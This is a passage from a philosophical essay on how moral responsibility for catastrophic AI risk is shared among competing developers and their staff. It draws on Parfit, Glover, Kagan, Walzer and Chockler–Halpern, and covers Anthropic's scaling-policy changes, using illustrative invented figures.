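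The test also works when no single act is enough. Suppose three factories each release a tonne of a chemical into a river, and two tonnes will kill the fish. If any one factory had released nothing, the fish would still have died. But the tonnes from any two factories are a sufficient set, and the set needs both. All three factories therefore helped to kill the fish.

Replacement cases are slightly different because the replacement never acts. Suppose a developer's model causes a disaster, and a rival had an equally dangerous model that it would have released if the developer had held back. Under the but-for test, the developer again caused nothing. Under the sufficient-set test, the developer did cause the disaster, because that test considers only conditions that were actually present, and the rival never released its model. William Rowe describes a case that works the same way, in which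 a woman throws a railway switch while Peter stands ready to throw it.

A developer could admit that its model caused a disaster and still argue that it did nothing wrong. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y causes the death, but Parfit thinks he acts rightly because the man was about to die anyway. Y also had an excellent reason to act, which was to save a life. A developer would need a comparable reason, and its own revenue would hardly qualify.

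### No difference and a small difference

People often say that an act makes no difference when they mean that the difference is small. Glover uses an example to show how much this matters. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return, but they now have moral doubts about taking a whole lunch, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which contain a hundred beans apiece. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, even though the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

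Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should divide it among the acts that add up to it. If a hundred acts like mine cause a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. He treats elections differently, because winning isn't a matter of degree. Once a candidate has enough votes to win, an extra vote doesn't change who takes office.

Parfit's 1988 draft has an even simpler illustration. Many people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to thirsty men in the desert. If the cart has room, another pint gives every man another drop. If the cart is already full, another pint will overflow and the men will drink no more. The replacement argument works only if a developer's situation resembles the full cart, where adding more makes no difference. Showing that the rest of the industry is very large is not enough.

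Even a very small change in risk can matter a great deal when the stakes are high enough. Parfit observes that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about, but a nuclear engineer should certainly think about the same chance of killing a million people. To apply this to AI with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% risk that AI will cause human extinction, and one developer could lower it to 9.9% by stopping. With 8 billion people alive, that reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million lives in expectation. Those lives are worth just as much even though a 9.9% risk remains.

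Replacement is partial if rivals put back some of the danger that the developer removed. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Share of the danger that rivals put back | Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 8 million |
| 75% | 9.975% | 2 million |
| 99% | 9.999% | 80,000 |
| All | 10% | 0 |

Only the last row supports the claim that stopping makes no difference, and the developer would have to be sure that row described its situation. If it thought there was a 90% chance of complete replacement and a 10% chance of none, stopping would still save 800,000 lives in expectation.

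Rivals might also put back all of the danger, but only after a delay. If the delay were a year, then in the 0.1% of cases where this matters, 8 billion people would live for one more year, which comes to 8 million years of life in expectation. If people would otherwise have lived for another 40 years on average, that is worth as much as saving 200,000 lives. Researchers might also use the extra year to make AI safer. If they removed a tenth of the danger that rivals would have put back, they would save a further 800,000 lives in expectation. A delay could also do harm, such as by making new medicines arrive later, and a full calculation would subtract that harm.

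These calculations assume that a developer reduces the danger by stopping. A developer that believes its rivals would be more careless can use the same reasoning to argue for staying. But this differs from the defence that someone else would have built the technology anyway, because it depends on the developer's participation making a difference.

### Chickens, T-shirts and tiny chances

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends crediting someone with a fraction of an effect even when their act will most likely have no effect at all. His example is buying a chicken from a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 only after he has sold 25. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers the order for a whole crate. If you don't know where you are in the sequence, you have a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. The expected effect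 is the suffering of one chicken, just as if the butcher had ordered a new chicken after every sale.

If *n* people act, exactly one of their acts triggers a harm of size *B*, and you are equally likely to be any of them, the expected harm from your act is *B*/*n*, which is also the average harm per act. The two are equal for any *n*, because you have a 1/*n* chance of triggering a harm *n* times the average.

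Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, denies that the chances are always equal. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and for years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the unsold shirts in his stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000, but a customer who knows his sales figures knows that this month's sales will almost certainly be far below that. Buying a shirt would have an expected effect of one extra shirt if the customer had a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. The real chance is far lower, so buying a shirt has almost no expected effect.

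The philosopher Julia Nefsky shares these doubts. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports her view that appeals to expected value face two kinds of case, those with a tiny chance of a large effect and those where the effect itself is tiny. For the first kind, she draws on Budolfson's point about spare capacity. An example of the second is Kagan's torture machine, which has a thousand switches, each raising the current by too little for the victim to feel. Kagan argues that some switch must change how bad the victim says the pain is, so this case has a trigger too. Nefsky replied in 2011 that no such switch need exist, because the boundary between one level of pain and the next may be vague.

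The dispute about vague pains matters less for AI, where the worry is a chance of harm that everyone would notice. Budolfson's point about spare capacity matters more, especially for staff. If a company has twenty good applicants for every research post, it can probably replace a researcher within weeks, so one who resigns cannot assume that her resignation will have the average effect of all resignations. But a company that pays far above the going rate to keep a particular researcher presumably doesn't believe that the next applicant would do as well.

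*When is Inefficacy Objectionable?*, a 2020 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's restraint useless often apply to a group as well. Spare capacity is one such reason. If it would take two hundred resignations to exhaust the queue of applicants, fifty people who resign together will achieve no more than one person who resigns alone. This would show that the fifty have no shared duty to resign, rather than that each is excused from one, at least if slowing the company is the only point of resigning.

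Developers are in a different position from shoppers and most staff, because there are only a handful of them and they watch one another closely. The others have much less spare capacity to offset what one developer does. In Gan's model of three competing labs, when one lab slows down, the other two partly slow down too, rather than replacing the work it gives up. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which suggests that a modest step by one company has a small but nonzero effect.

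### What complaint do the victims have?

The replacement argument is strongest when replacement is complete. Suppose a developer releases a model with a flaw that kills a thousand people, and a rival would otherwise have released a model with the same flaw on the same day, killing the same people. The developer can truthfully tell the families that holding back would have spared nobody. The families may have a complaint against the industry, or against the government that failed to control it, but it is harder to say what complaint they have against this developer in particular.

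By 1988 Parfit no longer believed that X and Y act wrongly because of what they do together. He now thought that, in the sense that matters morally, I harm you only if my act is worse for you than what would otherwise have happened, so neither gunman harmed his victim. Parfit also held that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each member of a group is blameless, the group is blameless too. *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* makes a related point in the developer's favour. The post argues that if we really cannot bring about some good result, a moral theory is hardly at fault for telling us that we need not try.

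Parfit thought the gunmen could still be blamed, because blame depends on what people intend and have reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was trying to kill a man who, as far as he knew, would otherwise have lived. If the two had agreed to shoot, each had already done wrong by making it likely that the other would fire. Parfit thought that even a gunman who was certain the other would shoot, and had done nothing to encourage him, might deserve blame if he fired from a bad motive.

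Few developers could claim to be like that last gunman. They cannot be certain what their rivals will do, and each encourages the others by competing. OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first, and some of OpenAI's researchers later started Anthropic. Each new company is another replacement that the existing ones can cite. A developer that helped create its own replacements is more like the gunmen who had an agreement, even if it made no agreement itself.

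Parfit's view also rests on the assumption that victims can complain only about being worse off. But they may object to what someone did to them even if it left them no worse off. Suppose two thieves are watching a wallet you left on a café table, and the quicker one takes it. He can say that you would have lost it anyway, but he still stole it, and you would still expect him to give it back. Budolfson grants that, on a view that gives people rights, someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him. Similarly, people who never agreed to let a developer gamble with their lives could say that it had no right to do so.

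Two philosophical accounts try to explain such complaints without claiming that each act made things worse. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that each act in Parfit's cases has a causal relation to a specific harm, and that this may make the act wrong whether or not it adds to the total harm. *Overdetermination and Obligation* emphasizes the intentions of the people who act. The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further and holds people accountable for joining a collective wrong, whatever difference their part makes.

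The defence also seems suspect because it gets stronger as more people become willing to do wrong. If one developer is blameless because its rival was ready to build the same system, the rival could have said the same had it gone first. The victims would then have no complaint against either company, though both freely chose to risk their lives. With ten such companies, each would have an even stronger claim to be harmless. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* applies this thought to arms sales. If a sale is wrong in itself, it is still wrong when other countries are willing to make it.

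It still matters if someone else would have done all of the developer's work. That removes one complaint, often the most serious, that the victims would have been better off if the developer had stopped. It also reduces how much we can ask a person to give up. We could much more reasonably ask George to let his children suffer if his refusal would delay a weapon by a year than if it would change nothing. An engineer with many possible replacements and few savings might therefore have a fairly good excuse for staying in her job. Her chief executive has a weaker one, since he could afford to leave and has more influence over what happens next.

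Rivals who hold back might also complain that a developer that keeps racing treats them unfairly. Glover compares a man who stops helping to push a car with a man who stays at home instead of voting for a party that will win anyway. He sees unfairness only in the first case, because the first man makes the others push harder, while the second doesn't add to anyone's burden. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) replies that failing to do one's share may be unfair even when it burdens nobody. The disagreement hardly matters in an AI race, because a developer that keeps racing does burden its more cautious rivals by taking their customers.

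### Do people behave worse when someone else might do it?

Economists have tested whether people rely on the reasoning that someone else would do the same thing. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked students in Germany to choose between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would have killed without the study. When students decided alone, 45.9% took the money and let the mouse die. Others traded in a market, where a buyer and a seller who agreed on a price shared €20 and the seller's mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, 72.2% of sellers were willing to let their mouse die for €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers, the figure was 75.9%.

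Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, and one possible reason is that sellers think somebody else will trade anyway. But most of the increase in the share of people willing to let a mouse die appeared in the market with a single seller, where nobody could replace her and the mouse lived if she refused. Adding rival sellers raised the share by less than four percentage points. The larger market is also hard to interpret. It had seven buyers for nine mice, so a seller who refused might only have shifted the death to another seller's mouse. The sellers who traded therefore did not necessarily care less about mice than the students who decided alone.

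Another criticism is that students in the individual condition decided once, while traders went through several rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found that repeated decisions, rather than trading, produced the decline. This agrees fairly well with the small average effect of competition that Huber and colleagues found across 45 experiments.

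In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech dealt more directly with the feeling of making no difference. Some people again chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. Others chose at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share took it in the groups, and people's beliefs about whether their own choice would be decisive were a main reason for the difference. The researchers found the same pattern when the stakes were donations to charity, and it grew stronger when people repeated the experiment.

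Some of these people may have judged the odds correctly. If each of the other seven took the money 46% of the time, the chance that all seven would refuse was about 1.3%. Refusing then had a 1.3% chance of saving eight mice, which averages out to about a tenth of a mouse, whereas someone who decided alone could save a whole mouse for certain. The experiment shows that people do more harm when they expect to make less difference, but it can't show whether they were making excuses or weighing the consequences much as Kagan recommends.

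In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested the excuse that someone else would have done it. They compared situations where turning down a selfish option ended the matter with situations where another participant could then take it. People were more likely to choose the selfish option when someone else could take it instead, but only if no social norm classed it as immoral.

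The result suggests that people accept the replacement argument mainly when they are unsure whether the act is wrong, though the laboratory stakes were small and the subjects were students rather than companies. Nobody at an AI company would accept it from a colleague who sold customers' passwords and argued that a hacker would have stolen them anyway. There is no equally settled norm against training a more dangerous model a few months before a rival does. A researcher who publicly refuses to take part may do little to slow the training, but she can help create that norm and so make the excuse less convincing to the people who stay.

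## Is a careful developer justified in racing against careless ones?

A developer that keeps racing because it thinks its rivals are more careless is using a lesser-evil justification, the claim that a harmful or risky act is right because every alternative is worse.

A developer that claims a justification for racing, rather than an excuse, accepts responsibility for its choice and has to show that it was right, so sincerity is not enough. Suppose Rosa runs a red light to get blood to an operating theatre, and the hospital turns out to have plenty. She made the wrong choice. She may have an excuse if she had good reason to think the surgeons needed the blood, but not if she could easily have asked and didn't. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, someone who was negligent in judging an act necessary cannot use the choice-of-evils defence against a charge that requires only negligence. A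 developer therefore has to answer both for whether its beliefs about its rivals are true and for how it reached them.

### Amodei's case for staying at the frontier

Dario Amodei made the fullest public case that a careful developer is justified in racing against careless ones in his two 2026 essays on pacing the frontier, which means limiting how fast the most advanced models improve. In the second, Amodei says he thinks Anthropic can improve the odds for the whole industry through a "race to the top", and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

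Amodei means setting an example and using market pressure to spread responsible practices, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. For instance, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

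There is some evidence of imitation. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first scaling policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since. But companies can copy a framework without becoming much safer, and some might have written one without Anthropic's example.

In his September essay, Amodei also argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. The lost benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. These are reasons for somebody in a democracy to build AI, but they don't show that Anthropic has to, because OpenAI and Google would still be building it in the United States if Anthropic closed.

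Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals into both a race to the top and a race to superintelligence. He thinks the first doesn't make up for the second, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic has sometimes sounded less flexible. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

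His September essay also implies that a company that shortens the time available for alignment work does more damage now than it would have in 2023. He thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous AI goes wrong. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

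Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is too narrow to justify racing as the lesser evil. Even if developers could build AI safely given enough time, Anthropic's participation might make a catastrophe more likely by reducing the time they have. A company that uses the lesser-evil argument should also be ready to stop, or fall back in the race, if it finds that it is adding to the total danger. Outsiders can check whether it keeps such a promise only if it says in advance what evidence would change its mind.

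### Weighing care against speed

We can write the claim as a comparison between two risks. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if the careful developer stays out and leaves the field to its rivals. If it joins, there is a chance *s* that its own AI will be the one that decides the outcome, and that AI carries a lower risk, *c*. Its example may also make its rivals more careful, which takes *b* off their risk. But the extra competition speeds everybody up, which adds *a* to the risk whoever gets there first. The total risk if it joins is then

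*sc* + (1 − *s*)(*r* − *b*) + *a*.

This is lower than *r* when *s*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *s*)*b* exceeds *a*, meaning that the added care outweighs the added speed.

The figures in the table are invented. In every row, the rivals' risk starts at 20%, and the careful developer's own AI would carry a risk of 10%.

| The careful developer | Chance its AI is decisive (*s*) | Rivals' risk falls by (*b*) | Speed adds (*a*) | Total risk |
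|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | None | None | None | 20% |
| Leads, small speed-up | 30% | 2 points | 2 points | 17.6% |
| Leads, large speed-up | 30% | 2 points | 6 points | 21.6% |
| Follows close behind | 10% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 18.6% |

Joining lowers the total risk by 2.4 percentage points with the small speed-up but raises it by 1.6 points with the large one, even though the developer's AI is half as dangerous as its rivals' in both cases. Being safer than its rivals is therefore not enough to justify a developer in joining the race.

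The last row matters because a lesser evil has to be better than every available alternative, not just staying out. On these figures, leading is better than staying out if the speed-up adds less than 4.4 points, but better than following only if it adds less than 3. If the speed-up adds 4 points, the company can truthfully say that the world is safer than it would be without the company, but it should still ease off because following would be safer than leading.

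Nobody has measured any of these quantities. To know *a*, we would have to know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. Lifland's estimate that a six-week training delay gains two or three days concerns one short delay, not six years of competition. The copied frameworks are some evidence about *b*, but nobody knows how many percentage points they account for. Estimates of *r* and *c* are guesses about systems that don't exist yet.

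The gap between *r* and *c* may also be smaller than a careful company hopes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to end up less than a month ahead. With so little extra time, a company that cares more about safety than its rivals may not build anything much safer.

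A company can also have a stronger case for staying in the race than it had for joining. If Anthropic's founding made OpenAI and Google hurry, they won't return to their old pace just because Anthropic leaves. By leaving, Anthropic would lose whatever good influence it has and undo only part of the harm. So a company could be justified in continuing today and still be to blame for having entered the race.

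### The promise to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy included a promise to pause, which limited how far the company could rely on such comparisons. Besides the collective action problem, the company gave practical reasons for dropping the promise. The capability thresholds that it depended on had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also feared that it couldn't achieve the safeguards for later levels alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards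 or a pause.

Williams and Freund's analysis appeared on the website of the research organisation GovAI but gives only their own views. They disliked the change at first, and think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, but a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and justifies going ahead anyway will attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change to weaken their own commitments.

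Williams and Freund became more positive about the change on closer study. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause as promised, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic believed that pausing would mean falling behind. If it had used the footnote instead, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. But they added that a company that blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation than Anthropic was then doing. Amodei's later calls for legislation partly answer this criticism.

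Anthropic has also changed its starting point. It used to begin from strong safeguards and could weaken them because of its rivals, but now it begins from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close to building one. It will also delay to match its competitors if all those with such models can show that they have contained the risk. It makes no firm promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is when people most need to know what a careful developer will do, though it would "strongly consider" pausing.

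Anthropic's revised policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), introduced rules for defending a decision to go ahead for this reason. The rules cover "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that the company's own systems add relatively little to the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic relies on this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must compare itself with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must also approve the report.

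This is roughly what a lesser-evil justification requires, but the method has a weakness when everyone uses it. Suppose five developers each contribute four percentage points to a total risk of 20%. Each can truthfully say that the other four account for most of the danger. If all five treat that as a reason to continue, the risk stays at 20%. A developer can count its rivals' risk as unavoidable only if they would continue whatever it did, and in a stag hunt they might not.

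### When every compromise looks altruistic

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). In it, he says he believes that the company began with a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he worries that thinking your company is the most likely to do good gives you an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to do so.

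He thinks this helps explain how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also sees the loss of its promise to pause as a concession to competition. While he worked there, he was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that might make the company fall behind.

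Zarkesh also suspects that the argument distorts what developers believe about their rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the better it thinks of OpenAI, the harder its own acceleration is to defend. In the invented figures with the small speed-up, joining lowered the total risk from 20% to 17.6%, but it would raise the risk to 20.6% if the careful developer's AI were no safer than anyone else's. The case for joining can therefore depend on a judgement about competitors that the people making it have strong moral and financial reasons to get wrong.

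The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and later xAI each grew out of distrust of a rival. Their founders can't all have been right to think that their own company was the safest.

One of them may be right, though. People can have a motive to believe something that is true, and CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still finds its models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's. Former employees may also have motives for concluding that they were right to leave, so it makes sense to look at what Anthropic does when safety is expensive. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's answer that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were costly but thinks that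 in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its safety research, its work on regulation, and the sacrifices it has made alone, including using outside evaluators and delaying a training run. He still finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and that it helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on Claude's outputs. He also blames its hawkish view of China and its competitors for hampering cooperation. These are an insider's judgements, not measurements, but a company making this comparison is most likely to underestimate how much it speeds up the race and how careful its rivals would have been if it had trusted them more.

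### Dirty hands

Even if the comparison comes out in the developer's favour, the people there may still have something to feel guilty about. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in his 1973 essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* that a person can be guilty even when their choice was justified. He imagines a newly elected leader who has to decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will soon go off in apartment buildings across the city. The leader believes that torture is always wrong, but gives the order to save the people in the buildings.

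Walzer thinks the leader may have been right to order the torture but is still guilty, because the lives saved did not cancel the prisoner's claim not to be tortured. We should want leaders who feel this guilt, because someone who sees nothing wrong in such an act will do it again too easily. Walzer also thinks the guilty should face some penalty. He admires the assassins in a play by Albert Camus who are willing to die for having killed, but he recognises that there is seldom anyone who can punish politicians.

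Other philosophers find the idea confused. Kai Nielsen argued that a person who chooses the lesser evil does nothing wrong, even if that evil is terrible and she rightly feels bad about it. On his view, she would be mistaken to feel guilty, like a driver who blames herself for hitting a child she could not have avoided. But we would be uneasy about Walzer's leader if he slept well afterwards. We might also think he owed the prisoner something, which is hard to explain if he had not wronged him.

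We can see what a careful developer owes without deciding between them. Even on Nielsen's view, an act is the lesser evil only while better options are unavailable, so anyone who relies on this defence has a reason to try to make them available. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than your competitors, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater responsibility "to change the circumstances".

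Walzer would add that the company should not describe its choice as simply good. An executive who believes that his company is imposing a terrible risk to prevent a worse one should say so, including to investors. But executives can also perform regret, and if one speaks movingly about the burden of building AI while his fortune grows, we can learn little from his distress about whether the choice was right.

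The two cases also differ in an important way, since Walzer's leader got his hands dirty on behalf of citizens who had elected him and could remove him, while the head of an AI company is unelected.

### Risking other people's lives without asking

Häggström asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with two members of our family as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's then-upcoming decision to release GPT-5. Far more was at stake in that decision, nobody could calculate the odds, and OpenAI, unlike the driver, did not ask the people it was putting at risk.

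He asks for democratic consent, not permission from everyone affected. He thinks informed consent, as doctors understand it, is the wrong standard here. If each affected person could veto a large engineering project, there would be no such projects, and if some could not, they would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Democratic consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he saw neither condition met at the time of writing.

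A careful developer has a good reply to part of this objection. People never agreed to the risk from its rivals either, and if joining the race really lowers the total risk, the developer is protecting them. Similarly, someone who grabs the wheel from a drunk bus driver does not ask the passengers for permission first, and they will probably thank him.

That reply works for an emergency, when there is no time to ask and the passengers would plainly agree. It is weaker for a company that has been developing AI for years, has had time to ask, and faces objections from some of the people it says it is protecting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Neither the protesters nor the company speaks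 for the public.

The reply also doesn't address Häggström's question, which is whether the risk is low enough to impose on anyone. It only compares the risk with what it would otherwise be. In the invented example, the developer cuts the total risk from 20% to 17.6%, but the remaining risk is many times greater than that of jumping the bridge. It is hard to say how low would be low enough, and Häggström is wary of settling that by counting expected deaths when probabilities are tiny.

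The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development in exchange for its benefits, including protection from other threats. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have a less than 50% chance of surviving 35 releases. He thinks that developers are responsible for showing before release that the risk is small, and that their present tests cannot show this.

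A company can be right about the danger of AI and still be the wrong body to decide how much of it everyone else must accept. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but objects that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic and amount to trusting the industry to regulate itself. He compares outside evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on the energy company Enron.

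Amodei partly agrees, since he wrote in the same essay that "society must have a say". In November he proposed binding legislation. Mowshowitz welcomed his view that federal law should generally let states go further and should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. But the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, one of the items on Calvin's list, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei said the company could have handled that better as well.

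The passenger who took the wheel from the drunk driver should give it up when a sober driver arrives, even if he thinks he drives better. For an AI company, that would mean supporting limits set by a legitimate government, even when those limits end its lead. Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will find this very hard, because there will be reasonable arguments against almost any limit, and the company may not be able to tell those arguments apart from its own interest in staying ahead.

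## How is blame divided among companies and the people inside them?

A company that resisted such limits would do so through its people. Directors would approve the strategy, lobbyists would carry it out, researchers would keep building the models that gave the company its lead, and investors would fund the work. Rival companies would put pressure on them all. If the AI they were racing to build then caused a disaster, thousands of people could each say truthfully that their part had been small.

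### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article on the responsibility of public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. He argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether that person contributed to the result by acting or failing to act, and whether they have the excuse of ignorance or compulsion. Blaming whoever is in charge is simpler, but the people at the top of a large organisation often can't know or control what happens several levels below them. Blaming everybody, or the organisation as a whole, makes the official who pushed a bad policy through look no worse than the one who fought it.

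In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examines governance documents, public statements and reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He describes how companies divide oversight among engineers, lawyers, security staff, product managers and others, which can leave it unclear who is accountable. When competition shortens the schedule, reviewers have less time, and an ethics team that can only give advice may have no way to stop a release. Published material can't show how much competition contributes to these problems. Frimpong thinks some organisations can keep strong oversight under the same pressure, so an executive who lets it weaken can't simply blame the company's rivals.

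### When no member is fully to blame

Sometimes the individuals involved deserve too little blame to match the wrong, even if we know exactly what everyone did. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this can happen because a group's judgements may differ from those of its members. Suppose an AI company releases a model only if its testing was thorough, its safeguards work and its monitoring would catch misuse. Three managers vote on whether each condition is met, and the company releases the model if every condition gets a majority.

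| | Thorough testing? | Working safeguards? | Good monitoring? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company releases a model that all three managers think is unsafe, although each voted honestly. If the model harms people, List and Pettit would hold the company itself responsible, as well as any members who are at fault. Otherwise people could escape blame by setting up organisations that do wrong without any individual being fully to blame.

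But Ana, Omar and Chloe may also bear some blame. Any of them could have pointed out before the release that nobody in the room thought the model was safe. Whoever wrote the rule, or kept it after seeing what it could lead to, bears some blame too.

In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees argue that committees can produce responsibility voids, which are outcomes for which no individual is responsible. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and had an option that would have made them less likely to be a cause. They use a version of the sufficient-set test, so someone can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened anyway.

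Such a void is harder to find in the AI race. A developer that stops training frontier models makes itself less likely to be a cause of a disaster, even if it can't prevent one. A researcher can do the same by resigning. There might also be a void if nobody could have foreseen the harm, but executives who have publicly warned about human extinction can't claim that nobody could.

### Measuring each developer's part

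Even if all the developers are responsible for a disaster, we may want to know how much it depended on each of them. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed measuring an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k*+1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. An act is decisive if the outcome would have been different without it.

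They illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of her supporters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If she wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

Suppose five developers each release a dangerous model and a disaster follows. If any one of the models would have been enough to cause it, a developer could have prevented the disaster only if the other four had also held back, so each developer's degree of responsibility is 1/5. If the disaster instead required all five models to interact, any one developer could have prevented it alone, so each has a degree of 1. The table also includes a case in between, where any three models would have been enough.

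| Models needed for the disaster | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each developer's degree | Sum for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

As the last column shows, these degrees do not have to add up to a fixed total. Five developers can each be responsible to degree 1 for the same disaster.

Developers don't know in advance how many models it would take to cause a disaster. For this kind of uncertainty, Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it believes when it acts. Suppose one of five developers releases its model, expects the other four to do the same, and thinks it equally likely that a disaster needs one model or all five. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame is the average, 0.6. This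 is narrower than ordinary blame because it ignores motives and excuses.

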